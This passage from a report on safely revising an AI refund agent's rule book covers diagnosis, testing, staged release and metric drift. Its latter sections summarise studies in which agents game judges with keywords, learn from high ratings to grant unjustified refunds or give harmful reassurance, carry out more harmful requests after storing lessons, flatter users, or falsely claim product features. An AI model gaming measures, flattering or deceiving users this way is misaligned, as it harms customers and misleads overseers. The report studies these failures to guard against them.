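| Reword a refund rule that won an earlier test | The same | Better results when the company combines both tests |
| Add an identity check after a credible report of fraud | Calls take longer | The report itself, plus a review date |
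| Remove an identity check | Customers may lose money they can't recover | Good evidence that a replacement protects them equally well |

Adding a check after a single report follows the same reasoning as the advice on testosterone, since the company would regret a needless check less than a second fraud. But new safeguards can do harm that nobody expected. The four-hour target for giving antibiotics to pneumonia patients must have looked safe too, because treating them sooner sounds like an obvious improvement. Whoever adds a protective rule should therefore write down how it might do harm and look for that harm at the first review.

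### Rare harms and the rule of three

An editor may point out that the agent has handled 1,000 calls without a single fraud. The rule of three shows how little this proves. If the true rate of fraud is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 calls, the upper limit is 0.3%. At 1,000 calls a month, the record is therefore compatible with three frauds a month, which would cost customers $60,000.

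A longer record helps only slowly. In the example above, the identity check costs $1 a call and a fraud costs $20,000, so the check pays for itself if it prevents one fraud in 20,000 calls. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company would need 60,000 calls without a fraud, which would take five years.

Those calls would also have to be made without the identity check, since a record with no reported fraud while the check is in place can't show how much fraud it prevents. The limit also assumes that someone notices every fraud. If only half are noticed, 1,000 calls with no reported fraud are compatible with a fraud rate of 0.6%. And fraudsters may call more often once they learn that the check is gone, which no past record could show.

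Poyer's memo shows a sensible way to handle a near-perfect record. It retired a measure of whether hospitals checked pneumonia patients' oxygen levels, because almost every hospital scored close to 100%. Hospitals no longer had to report these checks, but they still had good reason to make them. Similarly, the company could audit the identity check less often without removing it.

### Rules that outcome data should not change

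Some rules should stay in place whatever the retention figures show. Suppose retention rises by five points in a test where the agent falsely tells callers that cancelling carries a fee. The estimate might be accurate, but it only measures how much the company could gain by lying. The rule against lying exists to protect customers, and retention doesn't measure their interests. The same applies to rules the law requires and promises the company has made.

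Rules against rare but catastrophic harm belong in this group because the company could learn their value from outcomes only by letting the harm happen. Rules that protect the evidence also belong here, such as a ban on the agent editing its decision log or changing how the company counts a retained customer. An agent that could revise these rules could raise its measured results without doing better work.

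Closing these rules to automatic revision also guards against false positives. A nightly process that tests 180 useless ways of relaxing a rule, each at the 5% level, has a 99% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one is an improvement.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A company deciding which of its own operating rules to make firm faces much the same choice, although the constitution is not itself an operating rule. Firm rules are also easier to check, and they don't allow the kind of exception that undermined the protection rule in Bansal and colleagues' simulated business.

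The argument against fixed rules is that they preserve mistakes as reliably as good judgement, and medicine has had many protective rules that turned out to be mistaken. One medical society recommended giving antibiotics before endoscopy to prevent heart infections, then withdrew the advice. One trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues list assigned staff in ten intensive care units to wear gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient. Patients there picked up resistant bacteria about as often as patients in ten units with normal practice. If hospitals had treated such rules as unquestionable, nobody would have run the trials that cast doubt on them.

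The company can avoid much of this problem by keeping what a rule protects fixed and letting the method change. "Never change where payments go without confirming who is calling" could be a fixed rule, while the company can still test which questions confirm a caller's identity most reliably. If fraudsters learn the answers to the current questions, staff can replace the questions without changing the rule.

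People also need a way to change the fixed rules. The agent and its nightly editing process should not be able to edit them, but a few named managers could do so after reviewing the law, the original reasons for the rule and any evidence that it fails to protect people or harms them. Better retention would not justify a change. The list should be short, because fixed rules don't get the routine testing that might show they are wrong.

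## Drafting, testing and releasing a changed rule

Rewording a rule is the right fix only when its wording is unclear or wrong, so the company first has to work out what went wrong. If a caller who qualified for a refund never got an offer, the wording may be to blame. Alternatively, the rule book may have no rule for that kind of caller, the agent may never have opened the document containing the rule, or it may have read a clear rule and not followed it.

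### Diagnosing the failure

In the airline and retail study by Zhang, Ren and colleagues, the editor had to choose among these four explanations. For each failed conversation, it looked for a sentence in the policy or the rules that would have prevented the failure if the agent had obeyed it. What it found determined what kind of edit it could make.

| Diagnosis | Share of 715 diagnoses | Permitted edit |
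|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the situation | 43.8% | Add a rule |
| The agent never opened the document | 3.9% | Add a rule about when to open it |
| The wording is unclear or wrong | 8.7% | Rewrite or delete the rule |
| The agent did not follow a clear rule | 43.6% | Keep the rule and add a more specific one |

In one conversation, the agent charged a customer $100 for two bags that should have been free. The baggage allowance was in the document on new bookings, but the agent had opened only the one on changing bookings. The editor added a rule to open both documents, and in its next step copied the allowance formula into the one on changing bookings. Afterwards the agent opened the new-bookings document in only 40% of baggage conversations, up from 30%. But six of the 24 conversations in which it didn't open that document now succeeded, whereas none had before.

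An editor can also blame the agent for ignoring a rule when the rule itself is bad. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gave a small model instructions that included a deliberately bad rule, to write counts in words. The model then answered "five" where the test accepted only "5". Acting as editor, the same model diagnosed 12 of these failures and in six wrongly concluded that the agent had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. The editor had been told to preserve the format of final answers, but even after the researcher relaxed that instruction, only one of 11 new revisions fixed the problem.

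The company can check a diagnosis by deleting the suspect rule and rerunning the failed cases, much as Anthropic's engineers did with their length rule.

### Why rule books grow

The 715 diagnoses led to 572 proposed additions, 30 proposed rewrites or deletions, and 113 decisions to change nothing, or 19 additions for every rewrite or deletion. The editor's instructions explain most of the imbalance, because they call for an addition in response to three kinds of diagnosis, which together made up 91% of the total. The editor also couldn't change the company's own policy, so even an unclear policy sentence led to an extra rule.

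Human editors also tend to add more than they remove, and they have some reason to. They can learn from a failed call that a rule is missing, but they can't tell from a successful one which rules were unnecessary. Deleting a rule may also bring back a problem it was preventing.

Adding a more specific rule can work very well. One new airline rule required the agent to look up a flight's status whenever a customer said the airline had cancelled it. On the task that prompted the rule, the agent went from zero successes in six attempts to six out of six. But adding a second rule each time an agent ignores the first makes the rule book longer, and models follow long instruction files less well.

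*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this growth in simulated financial trading, where agents could revise their stored rules after each of five episodes. The text grew under all five methods that edited skill documents. The method with the shortest documents kept improving, while two with longer ones ended with worse results than an agent that learned nothing. But the method with the best final result also added a lot of text, so length alone is a poor guide to quality.

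The company can slow the growth by first testing a more specific rule as a replacement for the one the agent ignored. It should keep both only if they work better together.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Tablan and colleagues measured how much an agent can learn when feedback is immediate and always correct. They used 97 banking tasks in which the agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. Mistral Large attempted each task four times under each of three conditions.

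| Feedback after each attempt | Successful attempts | Tasks solved that the model never solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | – |
| Whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | 5 of 84 |
| The same, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 22 of 84 |

Corrections raised the success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, while verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. After a failure, a verdict shows that the agent's approach was wrong but not what would have worked, so without a correction the system let the agent record only what to avoid. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

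Even a correct lesson didn't guarantee success. After Mistral Large solved a task in the corrections condition, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With verdicts alone, it did so 88% of the time, perhaps because that condition added fewer of the harder tasks.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They ran each condition only once. The agent met the same tasks repeatedly, so the results apply best to recurring situations, and the benchmark's feedback contained no mistakes.

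The refund company can sometimes give equally good feedback. If the agent quotes the wrong billing date, a clerk can correct it. But when a caller was refused a refund and left in July, nobody can say what the agent should have done, because nobody knows whether a refund would have kept that person. Corrections are therefore more useful for rules about facts and procedures than for rules about when to offer a refund.

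### Does the failure guide the edit?

Rong He used public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, to test whether an editor that has just studied a failure will fix it. In most rounds, the software picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random. A model reads the log of that failure and proposes a general improvement, the agent makes the change, and the new version is tested. Since the choice is random, the chosen task should be no easier to fix than the other failed tasks. If the new version fixes it more often than the others, the failure must have guided the edit.

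Across 145 edits in these logs, the new version did not solve the chosen task more often than the agent's other failed tasks (8.3% versus 11.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so a large advantage for the chosen task is unlikely.

The proposals suggest why. Early in one run, three different failures all led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. This may have been a good change, but it had little to do with any particular failure. The model that proposed changes was also told to keep them general, and the agent that implemented them never saw the failure. The test can't show that the feedback was useless, because an edit that removes a cause shared by all the failures repairs the chosen task no more often than the other tasks.

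The failure had more influence when the editor saw both the question and its correct answer. In an experiment with the small model Qwen3-4B, revised instructions repaired the question shown to the editor 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time. But the overall score fell by 19 points on average, because the revisions made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. Over half of these newly wrong answers reached the length limit, lacked a final answer or used the wrong format. Most of the loss came from revisions that reworded the line on length and format.

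A second experiment prevented the editor from changing that line and also scored the revisions on new questions. Qwen3-4B repaired a given failure 20 percentage points more often when the editor was shown that failure than when it was shown a similar one. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. On the new questions, Qwen3-4B's scores rose only when the original instructions contained a planted error that caused many failures, such as a rule to round every sum to the nearest ten.

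A company should collect failures and look for a common cause before editing any rules. It should also store working instructions, such as the format of a refund confirmation, where an automatic editor can't change them.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Building mostly on high-scoring versions could explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine improved even if its edits were not aimed at particular failures. Its best version solved 50% of the software problems in its tests, although a typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. In Rong He's simulation, edits varied in quality but had an average effect of zero, and the system built mostly on the versions that scored well. The typical best score was 51%.

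In a real run without this selection, each working version replaced the previous one regardless of its score. The score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 rounds. The simulation used measurements from the same runs it was meant to explain, so it shows only that selection could have produced the improvement.

Selection works in this case because some edits are better than others. If they were all useless, the winner would still look like an improvement. Suppose the company tests ten new refund wordings on 600 callers each, and all ten leave retention at 60%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning draft will appear to retain about 63% of callers.

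If the drafts' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 4.4 points better than the average draft but will actually be about 2.2 points better. Testing the winner again on new callers would remove this exaggeration. For the refund rule, a second test would take another six months, so the company should discard weak drafts by reading them and replaying saved calls, then test one.

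Lin and colleagues found a related problem when they let an editor propose four drafts instead of one. The best available draft was better, but the gap between it and the draft the editor chose was larger.

### Writing conditions that software can check

Vague wording makes a rule hard to test. *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's coaching agent for players of a commercial open-world game. The agent avoids some vagueness by attaching explicit conditions to its advice. Before the model writes a reply, software checks each condition against the player's record and marks it true, false or unknown. If a line-up needs a support character and the player has none, the agent suggests an alternative. If the record doesn't list the player's characters, the agent asks which ones they have.

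On recorded requests, advice written as ordinary prose was correct 82.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the same advice with explicit conditions. When the researchers altered players' records so that a condition was false or unknown, the prose advice was misapplied in 18.1% of cases and the version with explicit conditions in 10.4%. This comparison rests on only 36 original requests, and one of the statistical tests fell just short of significance.

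The refund company could replace "at its discretion" with three conditions: the caller has been a customer for at least a year, is leaving because of the price, and has had no refund in the past 12 months. Software can check the account for the first and last, but the agent has to ask whether the caller is leaving because of the price. The company can also create test cases from these conditions by taking one saved call and changing the record so that each condition is true, false or unknown.

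Editors can look for unwanted effects before running any tests. In the airline and retail study, the editor reviewed each new or rewritten rule twice, looking for a conversation in which obeying the rule would break the company's policy. It blocked 30 of 220 edits this way. For 21 of those 30, at least one review found the rule would have stopped the agent from doing something the policy allowed.

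TactiNavi also links each condition to the rules that use it. For example, an editor who changes the question about why a caller is leaving would see that the refund rule depends on the answer. Engineers can combine these links with a decision log, which Liu and colleagues call a trace, to see which past conversations a change could affect.

The traces also help with complaints. Experts reviewed 48 cases in which a player had doubted the agent's advice and found that the advice was correct in 12. A method using the traces rejected nine of these 12 mistaken complaints. However, it missed almost half of the justified ones, so a company shouldn't close complaints based on this method alone.

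### The unchanged rerun

Language models' outputs vary from one run to the next, so some failed cases will succeed on a second attempt even if the agent is unchanged. Rerunning the failed cases before changing anything measures how many. When Liu and colleagues reran the old version of TactiNavi, it correctly answered 38.4% of the requests it had previously got wrong.

Anyone testing a new rule on past failures has to subtract the number that a rerun of the old rule also fixes. If the new wording fixes 45 of 100 failed cases and a rerun of the old wording fixes 38, the gain is seven cases, not 45. With one run of each version, the standard error of that difference is also about seven cases, so the company needs more cases or repeated runs to tell whether the new wording helped.

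Tencent had released 15 groups of changes in two rounds without making this comparison. Liu and colleagues later replayed 360 requests from after both rounds and applied four checks to each group:

- correctness had to improve on the requests the change was meant to affect, by more than chance could easily explain
- the share of later failures it fixed had to be at least half the share it had fixed during development
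- results on requests it couldn't affect had to stay within the normal variation between reruns
- neither correctness on other requests nor the share of requests answered could fall by more than three points

Only one of the 15 groups passed. Thirteen showed no gain beyond normal variation. The remaining group raised correctness by 25.0 points on the requests it was meant to improve, but lowered it by 20.8 points on other requests. Overall, the final version was 0.6 points better than the first, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4.

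To see how easily a team could fool itself, the researchers also wrote six fixes. These corrected about 40% of the failures they could affect, but an unchanged rerun corrected 38.4%. The fixes' average effect on correctness was close to zero, and all six failed the checks.

The test of the 15 releases could have missed small real improvements, because some groups would have affected only a few of the 360 requests. The same model graded the replies and ran the coach, and on its own it caught only about half of the errors that experts found. The study covers one game and two rounds of changes. But the comparison with an unchanged rerun takes little work, and any company that can replay its agent's conversations can make it.

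The refund company can use reruns to test what the agent does, such as whether it offers a refund to a caller who doesn't qualify, but not whether that caller would have stayed.

### Weighing repairs against new failures

Cases that went well also need to be rerun under the old rules. When Zhang, Ren and colleagues reran tasks that their agent had solved every time, it succeeded only 92.9% of the time under the same rules. Comparing the new rules with the original results would therefore have counted some chance failures against the new rules, and would have reversed 22 of the study's 60 decisions about whether to keep a batch of edits.

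They ran both versions again, six times per task, on a mix of failed and successful tasks. They kept a batch only if it produced at least four more successes in total, which 27 of the 60 did. They also withdrew individual rules that did clear damage. For example, one rule extended a procedure for basic-economy tickets to other cabins, and the agent then failed one task in all six attempts, citing that rule every time.

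The value of a change depends on both kinds of case. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a change improves the overall result if

λ > (1 − Z) × δ.

Here Z is the share of cases that currently fail, λ is the gain on those cases averaged over all cases, and δ is the average size of the change on the cases that currently succeed. Suppose the agent fails 100 of 1,000 cases and a new rule repairs seven more of them than a rerun would. Then Z is 10%, λ is 0.7%, and δ must be below about 0.78%. The company gains nothing if the rule breaks seven or more of the other 900 cases.

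This arithmetic counts all failures as equally bad, but often they aren't. A rule that prevents seven awkward conversations but allows one fraudulent payment does more harm than good.

Their validation test adds an allowance for measurement error, so it becomes harder to pass as the agent improves. Once few failures remain, the largest possible gain may be smaller than the allowance for losses and errors, in which case the test can't confirm an improvement even if there is one.

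Strict checks also miss some improvements. In Lin and colleagues' trading simulation, they cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but missed improvements in 16.5% of cases. The checks reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer drafts, and were no better at predicting how a draft would perform on new tasks. For a company that already has a working rule book, missing some improvements usually does less damage than accepting a harmful update.

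### Lessons on probation

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describes StepLearn, which lets an agent use a new lesson in its next step within the same task but tests the lesson before allowing its use in other tasks. The lesson's predictions about the results of actions must be correct in at least two later tasks, and in at least 67% of the tasks that give a clear result. StepLearn records each prediction before the agent acts, hides the lesson from the agent during these tests, and doesn't count the task that produced the lesson.

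StepLearn with GPT-5-mini succeeded on 84.0% of household tasks in a text-based world, compared with 71.3% for the best alternative. It also demotes or removes lessons that later prove unhelpful. Without this safeguard, average success over the five rounds was 7.6 points lower, and success fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth.

*EvoBelief* by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) requires more varied evidence. A lesson about how the world works must hold in separate tasks, with different objects and in independent tests. A success that results from using the lesson doesn't count as new support. When counterexamples appear, the system first narrows the situations where the lesson applies, and can then suspend or retire it. It keeps the evidence throughout, so a suspended lesson can return if later results support it.

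With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief succeeded 76% of the time on the household tasks, compared with 45% when the learned lessons couldn't influence the agent's actions. But neither this comparison nor StepLearn's shows how much of the benefit came from waiting for confirmation, since neither included a version that trusted every lesson immediately.

Lin and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their trading simulation. An agent that drew rules from single episodes did worse on new tasks than one that waited until several episodes supported a rule, although neither clearly beat an agent with no memory. When the market pattern reversed, the single-episode agent appeared to adapt better, but no method's adaptation was statistically significant. Waiting may therefore protect an agent from bad rules but make it slower to drop outdated ones.

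Two confirmations can be enough when an action nearly always has the same effect, as in a household simulation. They are very weak evidence for a lesson about refunds, because 60% of callers stay, and there is a 36% chance that the next two will both stay even if the lesson has no effect. A lesson about retention should remain on probation until the company has compared enough callers handled with and without it.

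### Releasing the new refund rule

The refund company now has a new wording with explicit conditions. If it can, it should change only that rule, so that it knows what caused any difference. But some changes have to be released together. If the new wording relies on a new question about why the caller is leaving, releasing either one alone would make no sense.

Linked changes need a joint test even if each works separately. On 26 requests affected by linked changes, Liu and colleagues found that new knowledge alone raised correctness by 7.7 points. But the combined effect of the new knowledge and new rules for writing replies was 9.6 points lower than the sum of their separate effects.

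Before the test, the rule's owner writes down a prediction. They might predict that the agent will make offers on 50% of calls instead of 40%, that six-month retention will rise by four points, and that calls about billing disputes will not change. The prediction about offers is useful because the rule is supposed to raise retention through more offers. If retention rises but the agent makes no more offers than before, the new wording probably wasn't the reason, unless the offers are now going to different callers.

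The release can then proceed in stages.

| Stage | Callers on the new wording | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in November | None | Behaviour on saved calls that the editor has not seen, including calls that went well |
| Small trial in late December | 10% for two weeks, or about 50 | Staff read every conversation |
| Randomized test from 1 January | Half, until about 19 May | First-month departures on 1 March |
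| Full review on 1 December | Depends on the result | Six-month retention |

The saved calls should come from customers whose calls were not used to write the new wording. Zhang, Ren and colleagues kept their validation tasks separate in this way, and the gains they measured on those tasks were within 2.1 points of the gains on the official test.

The small trial can catch obvious faults, such as an agent that offers the same caller two refunds, but it can't rule out less common ones. A fault that appears in none of the 50 calls could still affect up to about 6% of calls. The trial is also far too small to show anything about retention.

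The rule book should label the new wording as provisional until the review in December. The label should include the date of the review and the result that would end the trial early. An automatic editor shouldn't base other rules on a provisional rule, because the company may withdraw it. If other rules have to change during the test, both groups of callers should get the same changes.

If the results are good, the new wording becomes the default. The company still keeps some callers on the old wording for a follow-up test, because it accepted weak evidence on the assumption that it would discover any mistake later.

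Before releasing a changed rule, the company should prepare to roll it back to the earlier version. In TactiNavi's release procedure, each change comes with a record of its evidence, its measured gains and the version it replaced, so engineers can roll back linked changes together. Cai and colleagues mention another system, MOSS, that asks for a user's approval before it installs a change and can restore the old version if the new one fails a health check. A health check can catch a crash within minutes, but not a refund rule that slowly loses customers. The company also needs someone with the authority to withdraw the rule without waiting for a meeting when first-month departures double.

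Restoring the old text may not remove every effect of the new rule. The agent may have saved lessons while following it, and those lessons could still influence calls, so the company needs to find and suspend them too. It also has to honour any refunds the agent has already promised. It should still complete the full six months of follow-up on callers who had the new wording, because their outcomes may show that the early signal was wrong and the rule was worth keeping.

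## Detecting drift toward what is easy to measure

A rule book can drift from its purpose even if every revision passes its test. One reason is that the refund company gets far more results from quick measures than from slow ones.

| Measure | Time for one result | Results per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge's score on replayed calls | One night | 365 |
| Share of callers who agree to stay (20-point difference) | Four days | About 90 |
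| Six-month retention (four-point difference) | Almost 11 months | Two or three, because tests can overlap |

The company therefore bases nearly every change on a quick measure, even if everyone there agrees that retention matters most.

Suppose 50 of a year's changes each raise the judge's score but lower retention by a tenth of a percentage point. Together they lower retention by five points, a loss of 50 of every 1,000 callers. A test of a single change would miss this, because detecting a tenth of a point takes about 3.8 million callers per version, or more than 600 years of calls. Online platforms have rarely seen an effect change direction, but that evidence comes from single changes with effects large enough to detect.

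*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls this build-up prompt drift. Its symptoms include the agent treating similar requests differently and users reporting problems that the tests missed.

Frequent revision also tends to find weaknesses in the scoring method. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic revision process raised a model judge's score of its work from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did this by finding keywords that raised the score, without making the work more precise. The revision history showed no sign of this weakness. Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem, because a model can ignore or dilute its scoring instructions.

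### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law began as an observation about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports it, a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it to control what happens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording, about a measure that becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

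David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this can happen. Each one calls for a different remedy.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure matches the goal imperfectly, so top scores are partly error | The best of ten refund wordings looks better than it is | Test the winner on new callers |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Small refunds keep customers, but huge ones attract people who plan to leave | Stay within the range already tested |
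| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Loyal customers chat for longer, but longer calls don't make anyone loyal | Measure retention in a randomized test |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure | The agent records hesitant callers as having agreed to stay | Have separate software do the recording |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training of a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Longer answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long, and a model trained on those scores then writes longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the models tested were too weak for manipulation to be expected, but more capable ones might attempt it.

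Pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and that the law is more likely to hold when very large gaps are fairly common.

Rare, large gaps matter because a longer search is more likely to find one. Suppose one refund wording in 100 exploits a flaw in the automatic judge and scores higher than any honest wording. If the company tries ten wordings and keeps the top scorer, it has about a 10% chance of keeping one that exploits the flaw. If it tries 365, the chance is 97%. If those wordings also mislead customers, the longer search gives a worse result.

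### Holmström and Milgrom's model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how rewarding measurable work affects work that nobody can measure. In one example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not how much care the builder takes.

Suppose the builder will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide them. The value of a day's work is

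$1,000 × √(hours spent on care × hours spent on speed).

With a fixed wage, the owner can ask for four hours on speed and four on care, which makes the day worth $4,000. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder loses part of it with each hour spent on care, and so spends all the time on speed. Even if the builder works ten hours, the day is worth √(0 × 10), or nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one in this way, the best contract has no bonus.

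If the unmeasured task is valuable but the builder would do some of it anyway, a small bonus may make sense. When there is no error in the measurement, their formula becomes

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the builder's costs, is how much time the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains an hour. Suppose an hour of speed is worth $100, an hour of care is worth $150, and each extra hour of speed takes half an hour from care. The best bonus is then 100 − 150 × 0.5, or $25. If an hour of care is worth $200 instead, the best bonus is zero. If work on either task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be more than $100.

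The comparison with a human agent is loose, because a language model doesn't get tired or earn a bonus. But an automatic editor can make only so many edits, and a rule book has limited room because models follow long instructions less well. If the company keeps edits only when they raise a score, rules whose effects the score doesn't measure will get little attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks. One worker does everything that is easy to measure and gets strong rewards, while another does the rest with weaker ones. The refund company could let its automatic editor revise rules about billing facts, which software can check, and have people revise the rules on refunds and advice.

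### Agents that copy what earned good ratings

An agent that remembers past ratings can drift without any edits to its rules, by repeating whatever earned high ratings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model saw a record of past actions and their feedback, then a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the model reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

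Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that harmed users or the business in more than 60% of the cases. Without the record, none of the seven models made harmful choices. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the 60% shows how strongly such a memory can influence a model, not how often real companies have this problem.

In a second experiment, a simulated service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, in the previous ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

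This experiment used one model and only ten test requests at a time, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, a company that checks for drift once a quarter could miss a change like this for weeks.

### Later tests and remedies

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same design on 11 newer models, with and without a warning in the prompt. The table shows the share of harmful choices, averaged across the models.

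| Cases | No memory | Memory of past ratings | Memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The memory had its largest effect in customer service, where 10 of the 11 models made harmful choices in at least 90% of cases. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made none in any condition. In sales, most models often chose harmful actions even without a memory, so the ratings explain only part of the harmful behavior there.

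The warning's effect varied widely between models. It reduced GPT-5.2's harmful choices in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service. Two models did worse in sales with the warning. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar partial improvement when they told models to treat memories as references rather than rules, which cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

An agent can become less safe even if all its stored lessons come from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with all seven models they tested in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. A GPT-4o web-browsing agent carried out 37% of harmful requests without lessons and 51% with them. It carried out 38% when other text of the same length replaced the lessons, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

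Most of the lessons behind these failures described how to complete a task, which made the agents more inclined to act. In a minority of cases, the lessons had only fixed a formatting problem, which let the agent finish harmful tasks it had previously failed at. Storing examples of refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. A rule book built from completed calls may similarly contain plenty of advice on how to do things and little on when to stop.

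*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who rated risky shortcuts highly and cautious answers poorly. The agents also started with some misleading memories. By the third round, one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, gave unsafe answers to 84% of the questions. Safety instructions reduced this to 72%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 42%. On tasks that involved using software, the instructions and the tool together reduced the unsafe share only from 89% to 86%.

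Accurate feedback that covers only one aim doesn't prevent drift either. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) told agents only whether each answer was correct. With one memory system, the model Qwen3-32B solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 35% without memory. Over the whole series of mathematics tasks, its score on tests of safety, privacy, fairness and similar qualities fell from 55% to 51%. In some other subjects, these scores stayed level or rose.

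In their remedy, a second model judges how much each lesson helped and attaches a note about its risks. This generally improved scores, but the notes seem to matter little. Removing them lowered the safety score by 0.7 points after one set of science questions and made no difference after the next.

In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outside model reviewed each step while other models trained themselves. In a test of resistance to shortcuts from memory, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 73% with the reviewer, 44% with fixed safety instructions and 34% with neither. The reviewer helped the other five models less. The result is only indirect evidence about written rules, because the reviewer influenced how the models' weights changed, but it favours review by a model outside the revision process.

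### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

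OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

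The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was a poor check on a model that had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings.

This update changed the model's weights, so OpenAI couldn't undo it by deleting a sentence. A company that revises written rules can compare the old and new text, remove one rule at a time and replay saved calls. But it can make the same mistake if it uses callers' ratings both to choose rules and to test the whole rule book. Edits that are harmless separately can also make the agent too agreeable when combined. OpenAI's overnight repair shows that written instructions can change this behaviour quickly, and a careless instruction could presumably make it worse just as fast.

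OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. If the refund company did the same, staff who read the first 50 conversations under a new rule could stop the rule's release.

### Ratings with hindsight

Callers usually rate a call before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings made after the outcome would be a better guide for training. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The adviser could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them.

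The researchers also scored each decision by its actual value to the shopper. Buying a product without a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

A larger model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. When it chose immediately after the conversations, training raised satisfaction but pushed the true score below zero. One trained adviser falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. In the hindsight version, the simulated shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing between the conversations, and training then raised both satisfaction and the true score.

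The researchers then tested the trained advisers in an online study with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
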